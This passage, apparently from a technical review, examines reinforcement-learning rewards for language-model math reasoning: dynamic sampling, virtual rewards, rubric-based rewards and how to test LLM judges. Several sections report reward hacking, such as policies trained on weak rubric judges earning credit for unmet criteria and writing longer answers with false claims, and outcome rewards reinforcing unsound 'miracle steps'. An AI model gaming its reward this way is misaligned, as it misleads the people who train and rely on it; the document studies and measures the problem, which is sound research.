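Dynamic sampling was less impressive in tests by He and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 68.3% but needed 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dropping the uniform groups without replacing them gave 67.1% with no extra rollouts. Uniform groups contribute no reward signal, so dropping them mostly changes the size of the update, and much of the apparent benefit may come from that change.

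*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in task accuracy. But the procedure it describes can remove a problem's correct responses and keep its wrong ones, whereas DAPO discards whole groups, so this may not be a fair test.

Dynamic sampling also provides no training signal on the problems it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and instead varies the number of rollouts from problem to problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems. Neither method can check whether a correct answer was reached by sound reasoning.

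### Virtual rewards

AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, instead makes uniform groups produce updates. When the share of uniform groups passes an adaptive threshold, AVSPO adds virtual rewards to each one before computing its mean and standard deviation. These rewards don't correspond to any text, so the method needs no extra rollouts.

Suppose a group has eight correct rollouts, each with a reward of 1, and four virtual rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.833 and the standard deviation is 0.269, so each real rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.833)/0.269 = +0.62. In an all-wrong group, the virtual rewards are small positive numbers and each real rollout gets −0.62.

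Because all eight rollouts get the same advantage, the method reinforces a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as much as one reached through sound reasoning. In an all-wrong group, it makes all eight attempts less likely, regardless of which came closest. He et al. prove that, in expectation, this reduces the total probability of wrong answers. But if the policy almost never solves the problem, eight failures provide very little information about the right answer.

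The reported gains are still large. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% accuracy over five seeds with GRPO and 67.2% with virtual rewards. Applying virtual rewards only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and applying them only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%.

The GSM8K results call for caution because GRPO left all six models below their listed scores before training, and virtual rewards brought only one back above its starting score. The 7-billion-parameter math model scored 86.3% before training, 65.3% with GRPO and 69.7% with virtual rewards. He and colleagues scored the starting models with the better of two prompts, which may explain some of the drop, but at least part of the method's gain over GRPO makes up for a baseline that had got worse at easy arithmetic.

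### The step information already in an outcome reward

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that an outcome reward can carry some information about individual steps. This weakens another argument for process supervision, which is that outcome rewards carry no such information.

In the earlier group of eight, three rollouts are correct, and the advantages are +1.29 for right answers and −0.77 for wrong ones. Suppose four rollouts open with the same tokens, and three of those four are the correct ones. The shared opening receives all four advantages, which average (3 × 1.29 − 0.77)/4 = +0.77. An explicit process reward that scored the opening by the success rate of the rollouts sharing it would give the same number, (0.75 − 0.375)/0.484 = +0.77. The one wrong rollout among the four therefore gets credit for its opening and a penalty only for what came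 after.

Sullivan and Koller show that, in general, GRPO with an outcome reward has the same objective as a version in which each shared stretch of text is rewarded with the mean outcome of the rollouts that contain it. These rewards are close to the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*, except that the continuations are the group's own rollouts.

The proof assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally, which the original GRPO did not do because it averaged within each rollout first. It also assumes that training makes only one update per batch, so that clipping never takes effect. Many runs make more, including those of Yu and colleagues, which made 16.

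Rollouts also have to share openings, or the implicit process reward is just the outcome reward. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, 99.8% of groups contained some shared opening, though a few identical first words were enough to count. The shared portion grew during training.

GRPO can assign credit between steps, but only coarsely. Once a rollout diverges from all the others in its group, its remaining tokens are credited only by its own outcome, so a wrong step there still gets a positive update if the solution is correct. When every rollout in a group has the same outcome, the implicit step advantages are all zero, so the theorem does not solve signal exhaustion.

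GRPO counts a shared opening once for every rollout that contains it, so it can strongly discourage an opening with a slightly below-average success rate, even if that opening leads to the best solution in the group. Sullivan and Koller suggest a correction that adds little computation: divide each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share it. Their version beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest average gain was from 48.4% with standard GRPO to 55.8% with the correction, but that model had scored 51.8% before any training. These results are promising, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two small models and one training dataset.

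### A direct comparison in a small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process and outcome rewards by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO. Every run used five rollouts per problem and 580 training steps. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. The process reward was the fraction of the model's reasoning steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

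| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The model scored 33.1% before training, but it answered without written reasoning, so the results in the table shouldn't be read as gains over that figure.

Each result comes from a single run. He and colleagues provide a rough estimate of the noise: they found a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds when they trained a model of the same size with GRPO and tested it on GSM8K. If these runs are about as noisy, the ten-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training is probably real. The 4.5-point deficit of the 10% mixture could easily be chance, although Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted.

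The process reward did not clearly improve the reasoning. According to the abstract, it led to more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's measurements on 45 test questions show the opposite for process-only training. Only 22% of process-only solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome reward and 60% for a mixture with 90% process reward. The process-only solutions also deviated most from the reference length. The likely cause is that the reward gives credit for each matching calculation separately, without checking whether the calculations fit together.

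The experiment doesn't show whether process rewards made training less steady. No run collapsed, but 580 steps is short, and there were no repeated seeds. The longer, less coherent solutions are a bad sign even though accuracy rose. The result also doesn't transfer directly to a language-model judge, because a program compared the steps with the reference.

### What to measure before adding a judge

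Most of these measurements come from data that an existing run already produces:

- The shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups, as two separate curves. A combined figure can't distinguish a run that needs better grading from one that needs easier problems.
- The success rate on each problem, estimated from recent rollouts. If many are close to 1 and harder problems with checkable answers are available, change the problems first.
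- Held-out accuracy alongside training reward. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy. If held-out accuracy is still climbing, there is no hurry to add anything.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls quickly, the rollouts in a group can become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues countered this by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which costs nothing.
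- The soundness of about 100 correct solutions from recent all-correct groups, checked by people. If 20 are unsound, a judge has real differences to reward. If only one or two are, most of what it adds will be noise.

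## Writing the rubric

Checking correct solutions by hand also produces a list of the policy's mistakes, which is good material for a rubric. The designer then has to choose between one scale for every problem and separate criteria for each. The criteria can describe required steps or known errors, and can come from a reference solution, a stronger model or the policy itself. They can also stay fixed or change during training.

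### Six kinds of unsound correct solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, started from observed mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model from Google, drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students then labelled the solutions by hand, and the researchers used the labels to revise the list.

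| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The solution uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the true solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The solution tests a few cases and claims a general rule | Tries n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
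| Miracle steps | The correct result appears after invalid or disconnected work | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The solution assumes something convenient that happens to be true | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which is where the maximum lies | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error has no effect on the answer | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

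A rubric shouldn't penalize all of these errors equally. A miracle step leaves the answer without a derivation, so the rubric should penalize it more than a sign error that doesn't affect the answer of an otherwise sound derivation.

Stronger models made these mistakes too. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. But both models date from 2025 and the problems were selected for being troublesome, so these rates are weak evidence about newer models or ordinary problems.

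### Where unexplained jumps come from

To find out how the model could jump to a right answer, Mang and colleagues made it answer without written reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step, to list the model's top 64 candidate answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems whose solutions had contained miracle steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for the other kinds of unsound solution.

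The researchers think that memorization from pretraining is a significant cause. Luck is a poor explanation because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The competition problems were also hard for this model, which solved fewer than 20% of them in a single attempt even with written reasoning.

Still, appearing among 64 candidates is a weak form of recall, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation. If the probe used the hand-labelled solutions, the 83% is based on about 20 cases, and the 20-point gap is about twice its standard error.

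Whatever the cause, an outcome reward reinforces the jump.

### From a hidden flaw to usable criteria

Suppose the problem is to find the largest possible product of two positive numbers x and y whose sum is 10. A policy writes:

*The problem is symmetric in x and y, so the product is largest when x = y. Then 2x = 10, so x = y = 5 and the product is 25.*

The answer is right, but the first sentence is an unverified assumption. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the maximum is at x = y. For example, x² + y² is also symmetric, but it takes its smallest value at x = y = 5.

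Four usable criteria for this problem are:

1. Uses x + y = 10 to eliminate a variable or to relate the sum to the product.
2. Proves that no allowed pair has a product above 25. Any valid method counts, but symmetry alone or a few tested pairs do not.
3. Shows that an allowed pair reaches 25.
4. States 25 as the final answer, in agreement with the preceding work.

The flawed solution meets every criterion except the proof of the upper bound. A judge can point to the line that meets or fails each criterion, and no criterion requires a particular method. A short solution can earn full marks, because one line proves the bound: 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 100 − (x − y)² ≤ 100.

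By contrast, under the criterion "Explains the reasoning thoroughly and rigorously," a judge may well pass the flawed solution if the policy adds two paragraphs about the importance of symmetry. The same judge may mark down the one-line proof for being too brief. Training on this criterion would teach the policy to write more, whether or not the extra text proves anything.

Mang and colleagues wrote their rubric-generation prompt to prevent vague criteria. They ban terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking" from the rubrics and ask for specific actions that a grader can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

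### A general scale or criteria for each problem

A general scale, such as Tan and colleagues' three-level scale, takes little work to write because the designer writes it once and the judge uses a reference solution to determine what each problem requires.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compared general and question-specific criteria in medicine and science, where many questions have no answer that a program can check. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. A comparison run that applied the same four criteria to every question, such as correctness and conciseness, did worse. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires and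 how answers to it usually fail.

Their other experiments show how much the reference answer contributes. They tested models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians:

| How the judge assigned the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
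| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric produced about two-thirds of the total gain (7.8 of 12.0 points). A general scale used with a good reference solution may therefore lose less than the result for the four general criteria suggests.

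Which model wrote the rubric mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score obtained with its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

This method has an advantage on HealthBench because the test itself uses rubrics. Its relative improvement over an overall grade without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Small differences in score also mean little, since what appears to be the same configuration scores 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another.

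Rubrics can also make up for a weak judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. The benefit was only 0.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter judge but 2.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, so it did not shrink steadily with judge size.

### Weighted sums and overall judgements

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the results on several criteria into one number. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that are met and divides by the total weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common errors to avoid. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria together and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall and produced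 the 31% and 7% gains. Gunjal and colleagues consider the fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune.

The product problem shows why weights are hard to set. Suppose the upper bound is essential, the use of the sum and the attained value are important, and the final statement is optional. The flawed solution then scores 1.7/2.7 = 0.63, although it doesn't prove that the attained value is the maximum.

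Suppose the flawed solution's group also contains two sound solutions and five wrong ones that meet only the first criterion. Under GRPO, the flawed solution gets an advantage of +0.44, so training reinforces it. If proving the upper bound is instead worth 6 points out of 10, the attained value 2 and the other two criteria 1 each, the flawed solution scores 0.4 and its advantage falls to +0.10. Giving zero to any solution that lacks this proof lowers the advantage to −0.58. A rubric should therefore give no reward to a solution that omits an essential step.

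A judge giving an overall score can treat a missing proof as fatal without such a rule. But the designer can't tell from that score how much weight the judge gave the missing proof, or whether the judge was equally strict with the next solution.

### Required steps and known errors

Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from pitfall criteria, which describe known errors and seem the natural way to catch unsound reasoning. Models trained with and without them both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, which is within the noise suggested by the repeated configuration. Using only essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

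Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes will be common. They gave the model that wrote their rubrics a reference answer but no failed attempts, so it had to guess what the common mistakes would be.

The wording of pitfalls may also have caused trouble. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that a good answer meets them, but a published medical example reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes a bad answer. If a judge marks that criterion as met and a program adds a positive weight, the policy earns reward for leaving out the risks. Writing every criterion so that a good solution meets it avoids this mistake.

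Rubrics that only require things to be present have another weakness: a policy can satisfy many of their criteria by adding text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found weaker effects on HealthBench, where 22.5% of criteria require something to be absent, than on its own rubrics, where 8.6% do. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

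It is safest to draw error criteria from real failures. Xie and colleagues, for example, derive criteria by contrasting correct and flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues turn each kind of failure into a requirement. They address neglected preconditions by requiring a check of the domain, and miracle steps by requiring an explicit link between one step and the next.

### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues used their six categories to build a small judge, the Rubric Reward Model, in three phases.

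In the first, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The researchers instructed it to allocate points to the strategy, the calculations and the final logical argument, and to write the rubric so that any valid method was accepted. They dropped problems where Gemini's answer differed from the reference, since it was unlikely to write a reliable rubric for a problem it had got wrong.

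In the second phase, Gemini used the rubrics to grade its own solutions and the small model's from 0 to 10. The researchers sampled these graded examples so that high, middling and low scores were all well represented.

In the third phase, they trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the grades. It first learned to imitate Gemini's written analyses and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

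R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

A prediction of 7 when Gemini gave 9 earned 0.8. The finished model receives the problem, its rubric and a solution, writes an analysis and gives a score.

The researchers compared three ways of detecting solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. They measured each by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged solutions that are unsound) and recall (the share of unsound solutions that get flagged). The Rubric Reward Model reached 0.693 when they flagged every solution it scored below full marks. Qwen3-4B with the six categories in its prompt reached 0.549, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 0.381. But only the Rubric Reward Model had trained on Gemini's grades for this kind of work, so the rubrics alone don't explain its lead.

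An F1 of 0.693 leaves many errors in the reward. Among solutions with the top score of 10, 17.6% were unsound, compared with 98.2% of those with a score of 0. The policy would receive full reward for a fair number of unsound solutions, although higher scores still go with sounder reasoning on average.

### What training on the rubric scores changed

For the main experiment, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with Proximal Policy Optimization, once on the outcome reward and once on the rubric score. Both runs used about 9,000 problems, eight rollouts per problem and 200 steps.

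Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has the right answer and reasoning that passes a check by Gemini. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%. The test has only 30 problems, so the verified gain is about 11 problems, which is still a large difference.

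Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts passes, so one false pass is enough. In a comparison with human annotators, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 unsound solutions, or 3%. If a model produced 20 solutions to one problem that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning, and Gemini's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 45%. The verified scores of both models are therefore probably too high.

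The researchers also counted unsound solutions by type. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Unverified assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to the longer solutions that rubric training produced, which leave more room for small errors.

The researchers excluded from these counts every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, because a rubric reward can't correct an error that the rubric misses. That is reasonable for studying what the reward can influence, but it makes the 71% a poor estimate of the total improvement, since a policy could keep making the excluded errors without losing reward.

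The human labels show a smaller change. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers after outcome training (38%) and in 153 of 457 after rubric training (33%). This difference could be due to chance. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, so rubric training seems to have added sound solutions more than it removed unsound ones.

Mang and colleagues argue that the longer solutions are not reward hacking, because length correlates negatively (−0.24) with verified correctness. But harder problems could lead to both longer solutions and more errors, and a policy that had learned to pad its answers could show the same correlation. It would be more useful to compare length with rubric score across solutions to the same problem.

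The experiment also provides little evidence about long-run stability, because its runs stopped at step 200. The rubric-only run by Tan and colleagues was still improving at step 300 and collapsed only later.

### The rubric or the teacher

Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the examples for the reward model and decided which final solutions counted as verified. The gains might therefore come from transferring a strong model's judgement to a small one, rather than from the rubric format. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

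They give three reasons to think the format helps. Scoring against explicit criteria is easier than open-ended assessment, so an imperfect judge can do it more reliably. A finished rubric also works with any judge, and people can read and correct it. These are good reasons to use a rubric, but they don't establish how much of the gain the rubric caused.

The missing control is a reward model trained on grades Gemini gives without rubrics. Mang and colleagues call it too expensive, estimating 200 calls to Gemini per problem (ten solutions of about twenty steps each) compared with one call to write a rubric. Their estimate assumes a separate call for every step. One grade per solution would take about ten calls, and Gemini already graded multiple solutions per problem in the second phase, so this control looks affordable.

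The human checks support the quality of Gemini's grading. Of 1,320 rubric scores, annotators judged 12 too high and 7 too low. Gemini agreed with people 88.1% of the time on whether a correct answer had sound reasoning. The reported F1 of 0.90 is for recognizing sound solutions, so it isn't comparable with the reward model's 0.693. The same counts give Gemini an F1 of 0.85 for recognizing unsound solutions.

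Gemini also did not appear to favour the rubric-trained model, accepting 83% of its sound solutions and 84% of the outcome-trained model's. A biased verifier is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but they could have come from either the rubric or the teacher.

### Using failed criteria to guide new attempts

A rubric can also guide the policy in improving an attempt. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu et al., 2025) does this with a method called RGR-GRPO. OpenAI's o3 writes a reference solution and a weighted list of criteria for each problem. Factual criteria check intermediate and final results, and process criteria check for essential steps and valid logic.

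The policy generates seven rollouts, and the judge picks the best. If that attempt fails any criterion, the policy receives the problem, the attempt and the failed criteria, and writes a revised version as the eighth rollout. In the product problem, the failed criterion would be proving the upper bound. All eight rollouts then go into the update.

The revision was written with help that the policy won't have at test time, so its text may be improbable given the problem alone. Bi and colleagues reweight its tokens so that the policy learns more from the improbable ones. Too much text of this kind can destabilize training, and in their tests, entropy exploded with two earlier methods that mixed in outside solutions or critiques.

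A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 52.3% accuracy across twelve benchmarks with an outcome reward, 53.7% with rubric rewards and 55.8% with the revisions added. Revising every time, even when the best attempt already met all the criteria, gave only 53.8%. These figures come from the best checkpoints of 400-step runs, so they would not show a later decline.

Adding the process criteria to the factual criteria raised accuracy by only 0.2 points without revisions and 0.6 points with revisions. This is partly because a solution that meets all the factual criteria gets full reward whatever its process score. This rule lets the policy use unexpected methods, but it also does not penalize invalid logic if all the checked results are right.

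### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can lose its value as the policy improves, because a criterion that every rollout meets no longer separates good solutions from bad ones. Mang and colleagues also warn that a fixed judge may score valid but unfamiliar kinds of reasoning too low.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write its own criteria. The same model, under different prompts, solves the problem and proposes criteria for the reasoning. A separate frozen model checks which rollouts meet each criterion. A criterion is valid only if some rollouts meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2. The solver's reward combines the valid criteria with the outcome, and the criteria writer's reward is the share of its proposals that are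 valid.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, and three meet a proposed criterion. If two of the rollouts that meet the criterion are correct, the correlation between meeting it and being correct is 0.47, and the criterion is kept. If only one is correct, the correlation is −0.07, and the criterion is dropped.

With only eight rollouts, a criterion can easily pass the test by luck. If three of the eight happened to meet a criterion unrelated to correctness, that criterion would pass 29% of the time. More rollouts per problem would make such passes less common.

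Sheng and colleagues report that the method beat outcome-only training in mathematics, and that the self-written criteria gave a useful signal even without an outcome reward. But the method still keeps only criteria that correlate with right answers, so it has the same weakness as the automatic step labels in *Math-Shepherd*. If unsound solutions to a problem reach the right answer as often as sound ones, a criterion that tells them apart will not correlate with right answers, and the method will discard it.

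The test also can't work in an all-correct group, because correctness doesn't vary there. The correlation is undefined, so no criterion can qualify. Self-evolving rubrics can therefore add detail to groups with mixed results, but under this rule they can't restore the signal on problems the policy always answers correctly.

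## Checking the judge before training on its scores

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often its verdicts match those of human graders. This agreement rate is a poor guide to how the judge will work as a reward, because it gives every error the same weight, while training makes some errors rarer and others more common. The policy learns to avoid the kinds of sound solution that the judge wrongly fails and to produce more of the kinds of flawed solution that it wrongly passes. The judge used by Tan and colleagues agreed with human graders 91.2% of the time, but a policy trained on its scores alone collapsed.

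Agreement also depends on the share of test solutions that are sound. If 95% are sound, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. The rate at which the judge passes the policy's own unsound solutions is a more useful measure.

### How many passes are false

Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones. If s is the share of solutions that are sound, then

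share of passes that are false = 0.1(1 − s) / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

On hard problems, perhaps only 5% of solutions are sound. If a judge classifies 90% of sound solutions and 90% of unsound ones correctly, then out of 1,000 solutions it passes 45 of the 50 sound ones and 95 of the 950 unsound ones. So 95 of the 140 solutions it passes, or 68%, are unsound.

Now suppose a program first removes every solution with a wrong final answer, and 82% of the remaining solutions are sound. Out of every 1,000 that remain, the judge passes 738 sound and 18 unsound solutions, so about 2% of its passes are false. The judge still agrees with people 90% of the time, but its passes are far more reliable because the answer check has already removed most unsound solutions.

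The 82% is realistic for moderately hard competition problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts check solutions from twelve open models. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose steeply with difficulty, and the last column shows what the judge in the example would make of each set:

| Problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Passes that would be false |
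|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 2.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 5.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 10.7% |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the judge catches unsound solutions equally often whether or not the answer is right, but a wrong answer often reveals the mistake. If the judge passed 30% of unsound solutions with right answers in the 82% example, 7% of its passes would be false, which is still about a tenth of 68%.

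### What a stronger judge fixes

The false-pass rate can also rise during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. One pair of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward.

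Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members marked as unmet.

| Medical / science | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Agreement with human experts (macro-F1) | 76.3 / 74.5 | 80.2 / 80.1 |
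| Exploitation rate | rose from 39% to 65% / from 63% to 75% | 15–21% / 19–28%, with no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, graded without a rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 / −1.65 | −0.95 / −0.31 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The two judges differed by only four to six points on this measure, but training with them produced very different results. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

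The exploitation rate can overstate exploitation. A judge that changes its verdicts at random also creates new credits that the panel rejects, and the rate can rise because real improvements become rarer. Neither effect fully explains the weak judge's results, since its reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. But the strong judge's rate of 15–28% may be largely ordinary disagreement. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the human experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel isn't necessarily right when the two differ. Each configuration also had only one training run.

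The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge marked a criterion as met when the response met only some of its requirements, credited the response with something it hadn't stated, or accepted a loosely related claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria into single requirements should therefore help with either judge.

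A stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Training improved completeness by about one point on the seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics mostly rewarded including more content, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, some of them false. A test of the judge should therefore also compare rubric scores with overall human preferences.

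Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The method relies on the policy answering well when given the rubric, which it may not do in hard mathematics.

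### Finding the first wrong step

A judge that scores individual steps has to locate errors as well as detect them. ProcessBench tests this on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark stops at the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong premise, so it is debatable whether they count as correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a judge can't score well by marking every solution correct.

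The two accuracies are more informative than the F1 score. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model accepted 96.3% of correct solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of flawed ones. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a specialized 14-billion-parameter model that accepted 78.3% of correct solutions and located the error in 72.5% of flawed ones. Its average F1 over all four sets was 75.8, below the 87.9 that OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-mini scored in 2024.

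A judge can have low accuracy on flawed solutions because it accepts them or because it rejects them at the wrong step, two errors that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes. Rejecting a solution at the wrong step does no harm if the judge only passes or fails whole solutions, but it penalizes the wrong text if the reward applies to single steps.

Success on ProcessBench carries over poorly to harder proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. The best process reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, while GPT-5 had the highest score, 69.7. Newer models probably do better, but it is still relevant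 that the weaker judges failed by accepting almost every step. GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones.

Labelling individual steps also seems easier than finding the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on synthetic symbolic problems. The strongest, Gemini-3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of cases. The first error is hard to find partly because a mistake may become visible only several steps later, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. Reasoning models also explore ideas and then abandon them, and a judge that sees only the text so far may mistake such a detour for an error. When Zhang and colleagues also showed their judge the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, down from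 37.6%.

More thinking time helps a judge, but repeated quick judgements may not. Pandit and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6 by switching from low to high reasoning effort. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts brought no meaningful gain. Asking for a specific error may also help. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was much better at checking whether a proposed error was real (area under the ROC curve of 0.90) than at judging a whole solution (0.68). On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

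### A test procedure

The check should start with solutions that the policy itself wrote for its training problems. Pandit and colleagues found that errors were easier to catch in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models, so the judge's error rate on another model's solutions may not match its error rate on the policy's. The check should also include solutions from a short pilot run that trained on the judge's scores.

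A fixed number of labels gives a better estimate of the judge's error rate when the labelled solutions are spread over many problems. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), the errors of answer checkers on rollouts for the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. Eight rollouts then carry as much information about the error rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. If a judge's errors cluster as strongly, labelling eight solutions to each of 50 problems gives only about as much information as 85 independent labels, despite requiring 400.

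People should label the solutions without seeing the judge's scores. Even experts find labeling hard. Zheng and colleagues asked up to five people to check each solution, required three to agree, and still discarded about 30%. A team testing a judge should report disputed solutions separately instead of dropping them, because the policy will produce similar ones during training.

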